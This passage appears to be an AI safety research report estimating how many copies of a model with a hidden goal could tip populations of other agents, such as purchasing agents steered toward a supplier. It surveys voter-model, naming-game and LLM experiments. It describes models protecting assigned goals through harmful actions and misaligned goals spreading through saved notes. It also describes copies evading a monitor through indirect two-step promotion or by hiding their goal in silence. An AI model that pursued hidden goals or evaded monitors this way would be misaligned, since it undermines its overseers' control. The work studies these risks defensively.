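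Based on these figures, stubbornness seems to depend partly on deployment share. Suppose that all of M's copies recommend A, everyone else disagrees, and each copy hears from a random sample of agents. With *s* = 0.4, about 60% of a copy's peers disagree with it. A model like Gemini 1.5 Flash would mostly hold its position, while one like GPT-4o-mini would mostly give in. If M expresses its goal only 20% of the time, just 8% of agents recommend A at any moment. Each copy recommending A then faces 92% disagreement, and both models would usually give in at that level. A low expression rate may therefore weaken the zealot argument in two ways, because fewer copies push A and each of them has less support.

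Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also ran whole networks of 100 Gemini agents. When 20 agents started with "yes" and 80 with "no", the minority gave way every time. When the answers were swapped, some networks never reached agreement. Both models are now old, and neither had any reason to care about the answer its prompt assigned.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing something that a model learned in training. The researchers had three AI players talk and then choose whether to cooperate, over five rounds. One player had neutral instructions, one was told to value the others' well-being, and one was told to win by any means, including lies. The researchers gave the neutral player a personality questionnaire before and after the game.

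The neutral player's scores on four anti-social traits rose by 31 to 38 points out of 100 when it ran on Meta's Llama 3.3, and by 16 to 28 points with DeepSeek-V3.2. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, no score rose by more than 6 points. With Qwen 2.5, three of the four scores fell. The neutral instructions said little about character, so the player's answers before the game presumably reflected training, and Llama's shifted this much within one short game. Still, a change in questionnaire answers is not necessarily a change in goals. Bad company explains only part of Llama's change, because its scores rose by 6 to 17 points even when all three players had neutral instructions.

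Repeating the neutral player's instructions at every turn made Llama drift more, but adding statements that the player had agreed with before the game usually reduced the drift. A copy might therefore be harder to shift if its original commitments are repeated in its context.

A model can also show commitment to a goal by taking harmful actions to protect it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 with goals that it could keep only by doing something harmful. In a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in 45% of runs when the prompt spelled out the choice, and in 25% when it had to work out which action would save the goal. When it also had to find the relevant messages, the rate fell to 3%.

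In 84% of those runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor declined it, so the 3% doesn't show that it was willing to give up the goal. Of the remaining 16%, about one in six were harmful (2.8 / 16). A more capable model would presumably miss fewer of the messages, so its rate could be higher even if it were no more attached to the goal.

None of these experiments shows how firmly a model holds a hidden goal that it acquired in training. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert supplied the position in the prompt, Jaipersaud and Creager supplied the goal there too, and Chang and colleagues measured general traits. A position or goal in a prompt competes with later text in the same conversation. A trained goal is stored in the weights, which other agents' messages can't change, although those messages may change whether a copy acts on the goal. A trained goal could be much harder to override than these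 results suggest, or it could be so shallow that a few objections override it.

A more direct test would start with a model that has a trained loyalty, such as Lamerton and Roger's. Other agents would argue against the loyalty for many turns, and the researchers would then record how often the copy still acted on it. That rate should be used in *z* = *s* × *e*, since a rate from undisturbed copies includes some that would soon give in. Starting a fresh conversation would then show whether the loyalty comes back.

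### How copies diverge after release

A new conversation starts clean only if nothing carries over from earlier ones. Many agents now save notes for later sessions, and Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether these notes can pass on a goal. They gave an early session a misaligned goal but no way to act on it, then gave a later session ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and the means to carry out the goal. The later session carried it out in 58% of runs when the early session's prompt had stated the goal, and in 18% when that prompt had described only what the agent cared about. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work.

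Two copies of M with different notes may therefore pursue different goals. An agent that doesn't run on M may also adopt M's goal, since Das and colleagues found that weaker models could pass goals to more capable ones. When many agents read the same notes, their number may be a better guide to the zealot fraction than M's deployment share. But an agent that follows a note isn't necessarily a zealot, because deleting the note might be enough to stop it. Das and colleagues used prompts to create the original misalignment, so the rates they reported apply only once a misaligned agent exists.

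If copies keep learning after release, their weights change as well. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026), training a model on a series of new tasks changed its internal representations even for unrelated inputs. The experiment mainly used one model and one order of tasks, and it didn't examine goals. Such training might weaken a hidden goal, leave it intact or change it into something else. If 40 customers each kept training their own ten copies of M, there would soon be 40 slightly different models to test.

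Changes after release could also make copies more alike. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that a model with mostly good aims might adopt a bad one in a few rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task. Testing before release could easily miss this. The aim could then reach other copies through shared context, or in future through shared memory stores and training that continues during use. As an example of a trait that spread after release, Redwood cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

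Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model to end up working consistently against its developers. It judged the outcome quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning, but expected the risk to grow. Ambitious, long-term goals are the most likely to spread, because a copy that has one gains from getting other copies to work on it, while a copy that only cares about its own task has much less reason to recruit others.

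In this scenario the zealot fraction starts close to zero and grows. If one copy of M acquires the goal and shares notes with 19 others, at most 20 of the 1,000 purchasing agents (2%) will act on the goal. If all 400 copies use the same notes, the limit is 40%, the same as if the goal had been in the weights from the start.

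## Estimating how many zealots it takes: the mathematical models

The number of zealots M supplies, whether 400 or 80, is useful only alongside an estimate of how many it takes to persuade the other agents. In published models, that estimate ranges from a single agent to nearly half the population. In the model from *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) alone, it ranges from a small minority to almost 50%, depending on the settings. Much depends on whether a persuadable agent changes its mind after one message, after several that agree, or after a long series of interactions with others.

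### Copying one agent at a time

In the voter model, a persuadable agent copies one randomly chosen agent at a time. Let *zA* and *zB* be the fractions of the population committed to suppliers A and B. The persuadable fraction is then *u* = 1 − *zA* − *zB*. Let *n* be the fraction of the population that is persuadable and currently backs A.

Support for A grows when a persuadable backer of B copies any backer of A, and it shrinks when a persuadable backer of A copies any backer of B. Mobilia and colleagues give the two rates:

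- growth: (*u* − *n*) × (*n* + *zA*)
- shrinkage: *n* × (*u* − *n* + *zB*)

Subtracting the second from the first cancels most of the terms and leaves *u* × *zA* − *n* × (*zA* + *zB*). Support stops changing, on average, when this is zero, which happens at *n* = *u* × *zA* / (*zA* + *zB*). Dividing by *u* gives the share of the persuadable agents that back A:

*zA* / (*zA* + *zB*)

We can also see this without algebra by tracing an agent's opinion back to the agent it copied, then to the agent that one copied, and so on. The trail has to end at a zealot, because zealots copy nobody, and the chance that it ends at one of A's zealots is A's share of all the zealots.

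Suppose 10% of the purchasing agents are committed to A and 40% to B. A then gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% of the persuadable agents, or 100 of the remaining 500. If the percentages are swapped, A gets 400. Mobilia and colleagues simulated 1,000 voters with the same four-to-one ratio, 144 zealots on one side and 36 on the other, and opinion centred on an 80–20 split, as the formula predicts.

Only the ratio between the two groups of zealots affects where opinion settles, so 1% against 4% also gives A 20%. Opinion settles faster when zealots make up a larger share of the agents. If each agent gets one chance to update per round on average, the gap between current opinion and the final split halves every 1.4 rounds when half the agents are zealots, and every 14 rounds when 5% are.

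With no zealots for B, the formula gives A 100%, however small *zA* is. Kitching and colleagues note that a single zealot is enough to bring any finite population to consensus, but this can take a very long time. If 40% of the agents are zealots for A, support for B halves every 1.7 rounds on average. If one agent in 1,000 is, it halves only about every 690 rounds. So the voter model has no tipping threshold in the usual sense, and when only A has zealots, adding more just makes A win sooner.

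Small changes to the rule undo this result. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) studies agents that also switch opinion spontaneously at a constant rate. This seems realistic for language models, since their output is partly random. In the formula, spontaneous switching at rate *a* has the same effect as adding *a* to both *zA* and *zB*. If 5% of agents are zealots for A, none are zealots for B, and *a* is 0.05, A gets 0.10 / 0.15, or about 67%, and never wins outright.

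The other agents may also find the case for A weak, perhaps because A is expensive. Tunstall (2024), in *How Social Network Structure Impacts the Ability of Zealots*, multiplies the chance of copying a backer of the weaker opinion by a factor *F* below 1. If a fraction *z* of the population are zealots for that opinion and no zealots oppose it, its final share of the whole population is *z* / (1 − *F*), up to a maximum of 100%. This creates a threshold at *z* = 1 − *F*, where the opinion takes over the whole population. If *F* is 0.7, the opinion ends up with a third of the population when 10% are zealots, and with all of it when 30% are.

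### Copies that push the goal only some of the time

Suppose M's copies ignore what other agents say, recommend A in a fraction *e* of their encounters, and recommend B in the rest. A persuadable agent that picks one of these copies hears "A" with probability *e* and "B" with probability 1 − *e*. The copies therefore add *s* × *e* to *zA* and *s* × (1 − *e*) to *zB* in the two rates. On average, each copy acts like *e* of a zealot for the hidden goal and 1 − *e* of a zealot against it. This follows from Mobilia and colleagues' rates, although their zealots always recommend the same option.

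The estimate *z* = *s* × *e* counts only the first of these effects. If there are no other zealots, the share of persuadable agents backing A settles at *s* × *e* / (*s* × *e* + *s* × (1 − *e*)), which equals *e*. If M recommends A three times in four, 75% of the persuadable agents end up backing A, and if M recommends A one time in five, 20% do, whether M runs 400 agents or 40. When M runs a larger share of the agents, support for A reaches that level sooner and opposition changes it less. If M runs 400 agents, *e* is 0.75 and another 100 agents are committed to B, A gets 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 60%.

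The outcome depends heavily on what the copies do when they aren't promoting A. A copy that stays silent instead of recommending B adds nothing to *zB*. Four hundred copies that mention A one time in five and otherwise say nothing would eventually win over everyone, because no zealots would be promoting B. At least in this mathematical model, a misaligned AI that hides its goal by staying silent is more dangerous than one that hides it by giving honest advice.

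Some researchers use "partial zealot" differently. *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues, 2020) studies "imperfect zealots", which listen to others but are less likely to adopt one of the two opinions. This better describes a copy of the model that other agents can persuade with some effort.

### The naming game

Agents that work together often have to settle on a shared term or file format, and changing an agent's habits may take more than one message. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) studied this in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, using a two-word version of the naming game in which each agent keeps a list containing the word A, the word B, or both.

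1. The model picks a random agent as the speaker and one of its contacts as the listener.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, choosing at random if it has both.
3. If the listener doesn't have that word, it adds it to its list.
4. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete the other word.

A zealot for A always says A and never changes its list of words. Every other agent starts with only B on its list and adds A the first time it hears it. The agent then keeps only the word used in its next successful exchange. When few agents say A, that word is nearly always B, so most agents that added A go back to having only B.

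Below a critical fraction of zealots, the population has a stable state in which most agents still say B. There is also a balance point with more support for A, and a population pushed past it ends up agreeing on A. Adding zealots moves the stable state and the balance point closer together until they merge and disappear, leaving agreement on A as the only stable state. Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2012), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, put the critical fraction at 9.79%. About 65% of the agents still have only B on their lists just below that fraction, but B eventually disappears once the fraction is exceeded.

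A finite population with too few zealots will also settle on A eventually, through a lucky run of exchanges. But Xie and colleagues found that the expected time grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the population roughly squares it. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so going from a thousand agents to a million doubles it. Among 1,000 agents, 50 zealots would in practice never displace B, while 150 would do so quickly.

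### Majority rule in small groups

In *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, Galam and Jacobs (2007) sort agents into random groups of three. Within each group, persuadable agents adopt the majority opinion and inflexible agents keep their own. The model then reshuffles the groups. If every agent is persuadable, whichever opinion starts with more than half the population wins.

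Let *p* be the fraction that backs A, and suppose a fraction *a* is inflexible for A and nobody is inflexible for B. After one round, support for A becomes:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *a*(1 − *p*)²

The first term comes from groups in which all three agents back A, and the second from groups in which two backers convert the third agent. The last term comes from inflexible agents who lose the vote but don't change sides.

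If 10% of the agents are inflexible supporters of A and everyone else starts with B, support for A levels off at about 11.5%. If support for A starts above about 43.5%, A eventually wins over everyone. As in the naming game, adding zealots brings these two levels closer together, and they meet when the inflexible share, *a*, reaches 3 − 2√2, or about 17%. Just above that share, A spreads slowly. With 20% inflexible agents and no other initial supporters, A takes 15 rounds to pass 50% support and 21 to win over nearly everyone.

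In a group of three, an agent switches only if both of the others disagree with it. Kitching and colleagues use a more general rule, the nonlinear voter model, in which an exponent *q* sets how a group's influence grows with its size. When *q* is a whole number, one can think of it as the number of randomly chosen agents that must all disagree with an agent before it switches. Solving their equation for the point at which B's majority collapses gives these thresholds:

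| Disagreeing agents needed | Zealots needed, with none opposed |
|---|---|
| 1 (the voter model) | Any number |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 30% |

The threshold keeps rising towards 50% as *q* increases. Asking agents to wait for confirmation therefore protects a population against small groups of zealots, but does little against a model that runs 40% of the agents and always pushes its goal.

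If *q* is below 1, a group's influence grows more slowly than its size, so minorities hold out better. Kitching and colleagues point out that experiments with people have found this kind of influence. With *q* below 1, the zealots may never win over the last of the other agents, but they could still get a majority.

### A threshold measured in people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on 194 people recruited online, whom they assigned to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and nobody knew how large their group was.

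Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates, who made up 15% to 35% of each group and always used a different name. In the five groups with less than 25% confederates, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the others adopted it. Where confederates made up 25% to 27% of the group, between 72% and 100% of the others did so. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

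The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold for these groups was probably between the two. Ten small groups are too few to locate the threshold more precisely. The participants also had no reason to care which name won, whereas a purchasing agent may have good reasons to avoid an expensive supplier. Centola and colleagues modelled a bias towards the established name and found that it raised the threshold only slightly, but they stress that 25% isn't a universal figure. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes thresholds of 20% to 30% as typical of such work.

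Memory probably explains much of why the threshold is so much higher than the naming game's 10%. In Centola and colleagues' model, people choose the name that would have earned the most in their recent rounds, and a memory of about 12 rounds fitted the participants' behaviour well. If only the zealots say A, the chance that more than half of someone's last 12 partners said A is about 1.4% with 25% zealots, but about 0.07% with 15%. Each convert then makes the next one more likely, so a modest difference in the number of zealots can decide whether A takes over.

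Shorter memories lower the threshold because a small number of remembered partners can be mostly zealots by chance. When zealots make up 15% of the population, someone who remembers only four partners has about a 1.2% chance that most of them were zealots. Centola and colleagues found that the threshold stays well below 50% even when people remember more than 100 rounds.

### Other reasons the thresholds differ

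Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that agents reluctant to drop old habits can be easier for zealots to convert, contrary to what one would expect. They ran the naming game in groups, using records of real contacts in a French high school. When groups that could agree on a word discarded the alternative only about a third of the time, a single committed individual among 327 (0.3%) typically won over everyone. When such groups always discarded the alternative, a single committed individual had no success.

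Reluctance to discard words presumably helps the zealot because nearly all early agreements are about B, and each would otherwise delete A from somebody's list. But too much reluctance prevents A from replacing B completely. With 3% of agents committed and an even lower chance of discarding a word, both words stayed in use indefinitely.

In *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities*, Pickering, Szymanski and Lim (2015) show that the critical number of zealots falls as the number of competing words rises. If the other purchasing agents are divided among ten suppliers, fewer copies of M may be enough to convert them than if they all start out favoring B.

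Groups with an even number of members can tie, and the way ties are settled can affect which opinion wins. According to *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a shared prejudice that settles ties in favour of one opinion lets that opinion win after starting with well below 50% support, even without zealots. A rule such as "if the panel is split, keep the current supplier" is one such prejudice, and it would work against M's copies until A became the current supplier.

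### Who reads whom

These thresholds mostly assume that every agent is equally likely to hear from every other. If that is wrong, zealots should be weighted by how many readers they have. For example, suppose M's 400 copies are committed to A and their daily reports have two readers each, while 100 other agents are committed to B and their daily reports have eight readers each. Each side's reports are then read 800 times a day, so in the voter model the persuadable agents would split evenly between A and B, whereas a headcount of zealots would give A 80%.

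*Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for opinions that are numbers, such as a rating out of ten. Each persuadable agent ends up at a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions, and stubborn agents seem to be most effective in well-connected positions. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the final opinions depend only on the network and on who is stubborn, even if the other agents become harder to persuade over time.

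Sparse networks can lower the threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that the threshold in the naming game falls from about 10% when everyone is connected to about 5% when each agent has four contacts on average. But Xie and colleagues found that once there are enough zealots, a sparse network takes longer to convert. In an extreme case in Tunstall's model, everyone in a small, isolated cluster with one zealot ends up adopting the zealot's opinion, however unattractive it is, because they have no other source of opinion to go back to.

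Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that divisions between communities make it harder for zealots to overturn a consensus. They also found that overturning one takes only about a tenth as many zealots when they are very active as when they are chosen at random.

Timing can matter even when everyone speaks equally often. In *The Effects of Communication Burstiness on Consensus Formation and Tipping Points* (Doyle, Szymanski and Korniss, 2018), the threshold dropped well below 9.8% when zealots spoke in early bursts and then fell silent. It didn't change when the other agents spoke in bursts instead. New copies of a model that all send their first reports on the same morning could therefore have more effect than their long-run activity suggests.

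### Zealots on the other side

In the voter model, an opposing zealot has as much influence as a misaligned copy. A hundred agents committed to B would reduce A's final share of the persuadable agents from 100% to 80%, even if all 400 copies of M pushed A constantly. An opponent could be as simple as a script that always names the cheapest supplier, as long as other agents read its output.

In models with a threshold, opponents can also block tipping. In *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011) give each of two competing words, A and B, committed supporters. If 10% of the population were committed to A and nobody to B, the population would switch from B to A. But if 10% are committed to each word, the population stays with whichever word it started with for an exponentially long time. The starting point stops mattering only when each side passes 16.2%,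 and the population then divides evenly.

In Galam and Jacobs's model, which uses groups of three, opposition adds less to the share of inflexible people a side needs. Side A needs about 20.5% to be sure of a majority against 15% inflexible opponents, compared with 17% against none. If both sides have equal shares above 25%, opinion ends up split 50–50 from any starting point.

M's own copies supply some of this opposition when they recommend B part of the time. With *s* = 0.4 and groups of three, M would seem to need an expression rate of 0.17 / 0.4, or about 43%, to tip the other agents if only *s* × *e* mattered. Galam and Jacobs's equation gives a rate of about 54% when the copies' recommendations of B are counted as opposition. At an expression rate of 50%, M's copies would be equivalent to 200 zealots on each side, and a population that started with B would mostly stay with B.

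### Choosing a model

The right model depends on what it takes to change a persuadable agent's mind:

| What changes an agent's mind | Model | Zealots needed, with none opposed |
|---|---|---|
| The last recommendation it read | Voter model | Any number, given time |
| The same, but it discounts recommendations for A | Tunstall's version of the voter model | 1 − *F*, so 30% if *F* is 0.7 |
| Exchanges in which two agents must settle on a shared term or format | Naming game | About 10% |
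| A vote in a small panel | Galam and Jacobs's majority rule | About 17% in groups of three |
| What most of its recent partners did | Centola and colleagues's memory model | About 25% with a memory of 12 |

Logs of past conversations can help researchers choose a rule. If an agent often switches after one contrary message, the voter model is the natural starting point. The agents that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested barely moved until disagreement passed a certain level, which looks more like a panel vote or a long memory. An agent that starts each task with an empty context has in effect a very short memory, so it may tip sooner than one that reads a month of notes first. Researchers can also look for the threshold in AI agents themselves, as *Indirect tipping* (2026) does, instead of inferring it from a rule.

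## Testing the threshold in populations of language-model agents

Researchers testing language-model agents have found thresholds from zero to the entire population, depending on the model, the opinions and the zealots' positions. After the zealots left, the new opinion survived in some experiments, but in others the population drifted back.

### Thresholds in the naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) ran a version of the naming game in which every agent used the same model. Software repeatedly paired agents at random, and each picked the letter Q or M. Under the rules in the prompt, both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt also listed the agent's most recent rounds, usually the last five, but didn't mention a wider population.

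To find the threshold, they filled every agent's memory with successful rounds using one letter, then had some of the agents play the other letter every time. They counted the population as tipped once 95% of recent pairs matched. These are the zealots needed, as a share of the whole population:

| Model | To replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2% (1 of 48) | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
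| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 42% (10 of 24) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% (5 of 24) | 21% (5 of 24) |
| Llama 2 70B | 46% (11 of 24) | 67% (16 of 24) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents who had all agreed on Q switched to M by themselves. Agents with empty memories showed no clear preference for either letter, so testing one agent with a blank context would not have revealed this tendency. The preference for M came from how agents reacted to their own histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Over many rounds, this small asymmetry led populations that started with empty memories to settle on M in all 40 runs.

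All four models are now old, and the figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs per letter. Its agents also remembered three rounds rather than five, which may have lowered its thresholds.

*Indirect tipping* extends the test to eight words for emotions and four other models. The researchers calculated the thresholds using a mathematical model based on the agents' measured choices, and checked that model against simulations. With a DeepSeek model, 3% zealots were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%. Some changes needed no zealots, and others were impossible with any number.

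A language model therefore doesn't have a single tipping threshold. If the other 600 purchasing agents have settled on supplier B, the threshold for moving them to A could be very different from the threshold for moving them back to B.

### Getting there in two steps

Zealots can sometimes succeed with smaller numbers by promoting a third option first. In one Qwen 2.5 population from *Indirect tipping*, zealots had to make up 17% of the population to replace one word with another directly. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third word, which unsettled the population, and then switching to the word they wanted. When they switched too late, the population settled on the third word instead.

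Fewer than one in five changes had such a workable moment to switch. Moving the population all the way to a third word before starting on the target took fewer zealots in total than the direct route in fewer than 10% of the routes tested. But the total matters only if each step needs a new group of zealots. The same copies of M could carry out both steps, so they would need only enough agents for the harder step.

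Copies with a hidden goal of sending orders to A might use a route like this, which an agent that always says "A" can't do. If the copies worked out that A could displace supplier C more easily than it could displace B, they might start by recommending C. A monitor that counted recommendations of A would not detect this.

Letting agents choose a third word also lowered many thresholds, even though nobody promoted that word. The thresholds fell most for the changes that were otherwise hardest to bring about.

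### Where the zealots sit

The naming-game tests above let any agent meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks. The agents followed choice rules extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five contacts and a few had as many as 100. The median threshold was 3% when the zealots were the best-connected agents, 16% when they were chosen at random, and 35% when they were the least connected.

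The typical population tipped when zealots held about a sixth of all connections, whether the zealots were the best-connected agents, the least-connected agents or chosen at random. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 contacts each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they held about 16% of connections (2.5% × 55 / 8.6). A random 16% of agents would also hold about 16%, and the least-connected 35% would hold roughly 17%. This similarity supports measuring M's share by readership.

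The threshold varied widely around these medians. In 27 of the cases tested, at least 95% of the agents had to be zealots. The effect of the network's shape also differed between models. Replacing the word that QwQ-32B agents favoured less took a median of 23% zealots when every agent could meet every other, but 7% when each agent had only four contacts. For the word that Llama 3.1 agents favoured more, the same restriction raised the median from 24% to 31%.

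### A response curve with two forces

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler set-up. Each agent read a list of every other agent's current opinion and chose one of two opinions to support. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing, and agents had no memory, even of their own last answer. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly with 50 agents.

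Let *m* be the fraction of agents backing A minus the fraction backing B. It is 1 when everyone backs A, 0 when opinion is evenly split and −1 when everyone backs B. For nearly all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chose A followed the same formula:

½ × [1 + tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures conformity, or how strongly the agent follows the majority. The number *h* measures bias, with positive values favouring A. A bias of 0.2 has the same effect as moving 10% of the population from B to A.

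Suppose *β* is 2 and there is no bias. If 60% of the others back A, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, and if 70% do, it chooses A 83% of the time. Because agents choose the majority option more often than its current share of support, the majority tends to grow.

The calculation includes zealots in *m* because the other agents see their opinions in the list. De Marzo and colleagues derive the number of zealots at which B's majority can no longer sustain itself, and they express it as a ratio of zealots to persuadable agents. Adding 35 zealots to 50 persuadable agents gives a ratio of 0.7, though the zealots are 35 / 85, or 41%, of the whole population. In general, a ratio of *r* corresponds to a share of *r* / (1 + *r*).

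Applying their equation to agents with a conformity of 2, all of whom start out backing B, gives these results:

| How the other agents lean | Zealots needed for A | Expression rate M needs if it runs 40% of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Towards A (*h* = 0.2) | 4% | 29% |
| Neither way (*h* = 0) | 16% | 54% |
| Towards B (*h* = −0.2) | 28% | 79% |

The last column assumes that M's copies ignore the other agents and recommend B whenever they don't recommend A. If they always recommended A, their 40% share would be enough in every row. At an expression rate of 50%, it would be enough only if the other agents already leaned towards A.

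De Marzo and colleagues checked the predicted thresholds by adding zealots in steps, up to 38% of the whole population, and then reversing the process. The observed thresholds were mostly close to the predictions, and some were below 10%.

Newer models may conform more. In all three model families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model usually followed the majority more strongly, although the difference was pronounced in only one family. Larger groups tended to have weaker biases. But rewording the prompt changed both conformity and bias somewhat, so two systems that use the same model may have different thresholds.

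### Why some populations stay tipped

By the same formula, an opinion can outlast the zealots who spread it. Suppose zealots win 90% of the persuadable agents over to A and then leave. With a conformity of 2 and a lean towards B of 0.2, each remaining agent chooses A about 92% of the time, and A's share settles at about 94%, even though the agents would have preferred B if opinion had been evenly split.

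If the lean towards B is 0.4, agents choose A only 83% of the time. Support for A then falls to 83%, and in later rounds to about 74%, 58% and 28%, and the population returns to B. The dividing line is

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) × artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a conformity of 2 this comes to about 0.27. A population with a weaker bias than that can stay at either opinion. With a conformity of 1 or less, it always goes back to the opinion it leans towards.

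De Marzo and colleagues showed both outcomes with Google's Gemma 3 27B. Groups that started evenly split on whether to classify people by self-identified gender or by biological sex moved towards self-identified gender. The researchers then added 35 zealots for biological sex to a group of 50 agents. The agents switched to that view and kept it after the zealots left. On renewable energy, the agents went back to favouring renewables once the zealots left, even when there had been 225 zealots for the other side, or 82% of the whole population.

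For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the 100 opinion pairs fell on the side of the line where a population can stay tipped. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

Naming-game populations can also keep a new word after the zealots stop promoting it. Once enough agents remember matching on the word, they can keep earning points by using it with each other. When *Indirect tipping* gave agents three words to choose from, the zealots could stop early and still succeed in 66% to 84% of the cases where a direct change was possible. In 3% to 13% of cases, stopping too soon let the third word take over.

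This matters for M because taking a model out of service may not undo what its copies have already persuaded others to do. Testing the remaining agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would give its usual answer when alone and switch to the answer the copies had spread when it saw the others.

### Populations that drift back

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found no such lasting effect. In the experiment, 12 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, had to decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Agents met in random pairs, earned points for making the same choice and remembered their last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced up to six agents with zealots that always dismissed the alert.

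The researchers also tried to predict the effect of zealots using data from populations that had none. They calculated from logs of ordinary rounds how often an agent dismissed the alert for each number of partner dismissals it remembered, from zero to five. Zealots add dismissals to the other agents' memories. The researchers assumed that agents would react to a given number of dismissals as before, and solved for the dismissal rate that would stay the same from round to round.

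| Zealots | Share of the whole | Predicted dismissals by the other agents | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 17% | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 of 12 | 42% | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Without zealots, the agents dismissed the alert about 53% of the time. When half the agents were zealots, the rest dismissed it only about 69% of the time, so the effect grew gradually and there was no tipping point.

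The predictions were less accurate elsewhere. In populations of 24 and 48, they were about three points too high under attack. For a second alert, the predicted rates late in the attack were 43% and 48%, depending on how long it lasted, but the observed rates were 58% and 60%. Logs of normal behaviour can therefore help predict how a population will respond, but relying on them for a task nobody has tested under attack would be risky.

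A clear rule made agents much harder to sway. When the policy forbade dismissing an alert with a missing record, the other agents dismissed such alerts about 1% of the time, whether or not six silent zealots were present. When the zealots also gave a reason, the rate was about 5%. An instruction such as "buy from the cheapest qualified bidder" might protect purchasing agents in the same way, provided M's copies can't mislead them about who qualifies.

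To test recovery, Magistrali and Shani waited until at least three-quarters of the honest agents were dismissing the alert for three rounds in a row. They then either removed the six zealots, replaced them with fresh agents, or made them honest. In all three cases, the average dismissal rate returned to between 52% and 55%. When they replaced the zealots, the rate returned to 53% whether the zealots had been there for five rounds or thirty.

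In all four runs where the researchers simply removed the zealots, the six remaining agents later crossed the three-quarters line again. This may have happened by chance rather than because the agents had a second stable opinion. When six agents each dismiss an alert about half the time, five will sometimes do so together for a few rounds. Some populations that never had zealots also crossed the line.

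*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a force that could cause this kind of recovery. The researchers had networks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents debate contested topics, then fitted several opinion models to the results. Adding a constant pull towards an opinion that depended on the language model and the topic reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%.

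Such a pull toward the model's default opinion limits how far zealots can move other agents, even while the zealots are present. Suppose that at each step an agent gives half its weight to what others say and half to the default. If 10% of the population are zealots, the rest end up 9% of the way from the default to the zealots' position. If 40% are zealots, the rest end up 29% of the way. When the zealots leave, everyone returns to the default because, unlike populations with strong conformity, this one has no second stable state.

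### Zealots that break up agreement

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports similarly small shifts. The researchers measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing how confident a peer was, and used the results to simulate 10,000 agents. Stubborn agents stayed 95% confident in the claim throughout. Raising their share from zero to 10% moved the population's average confidence by at most 15 points. But with Llama 3.1 8B, the proportion of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100% to zero, and with Qwen 2.5 3B it fell from 91% to 17%.

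The test may have been too short for the zealots to win. Each agent heard from one neighbour per round for 30 rounds, so on average it heard from a zealot only about three times, while the model's own drift affected every exchange.

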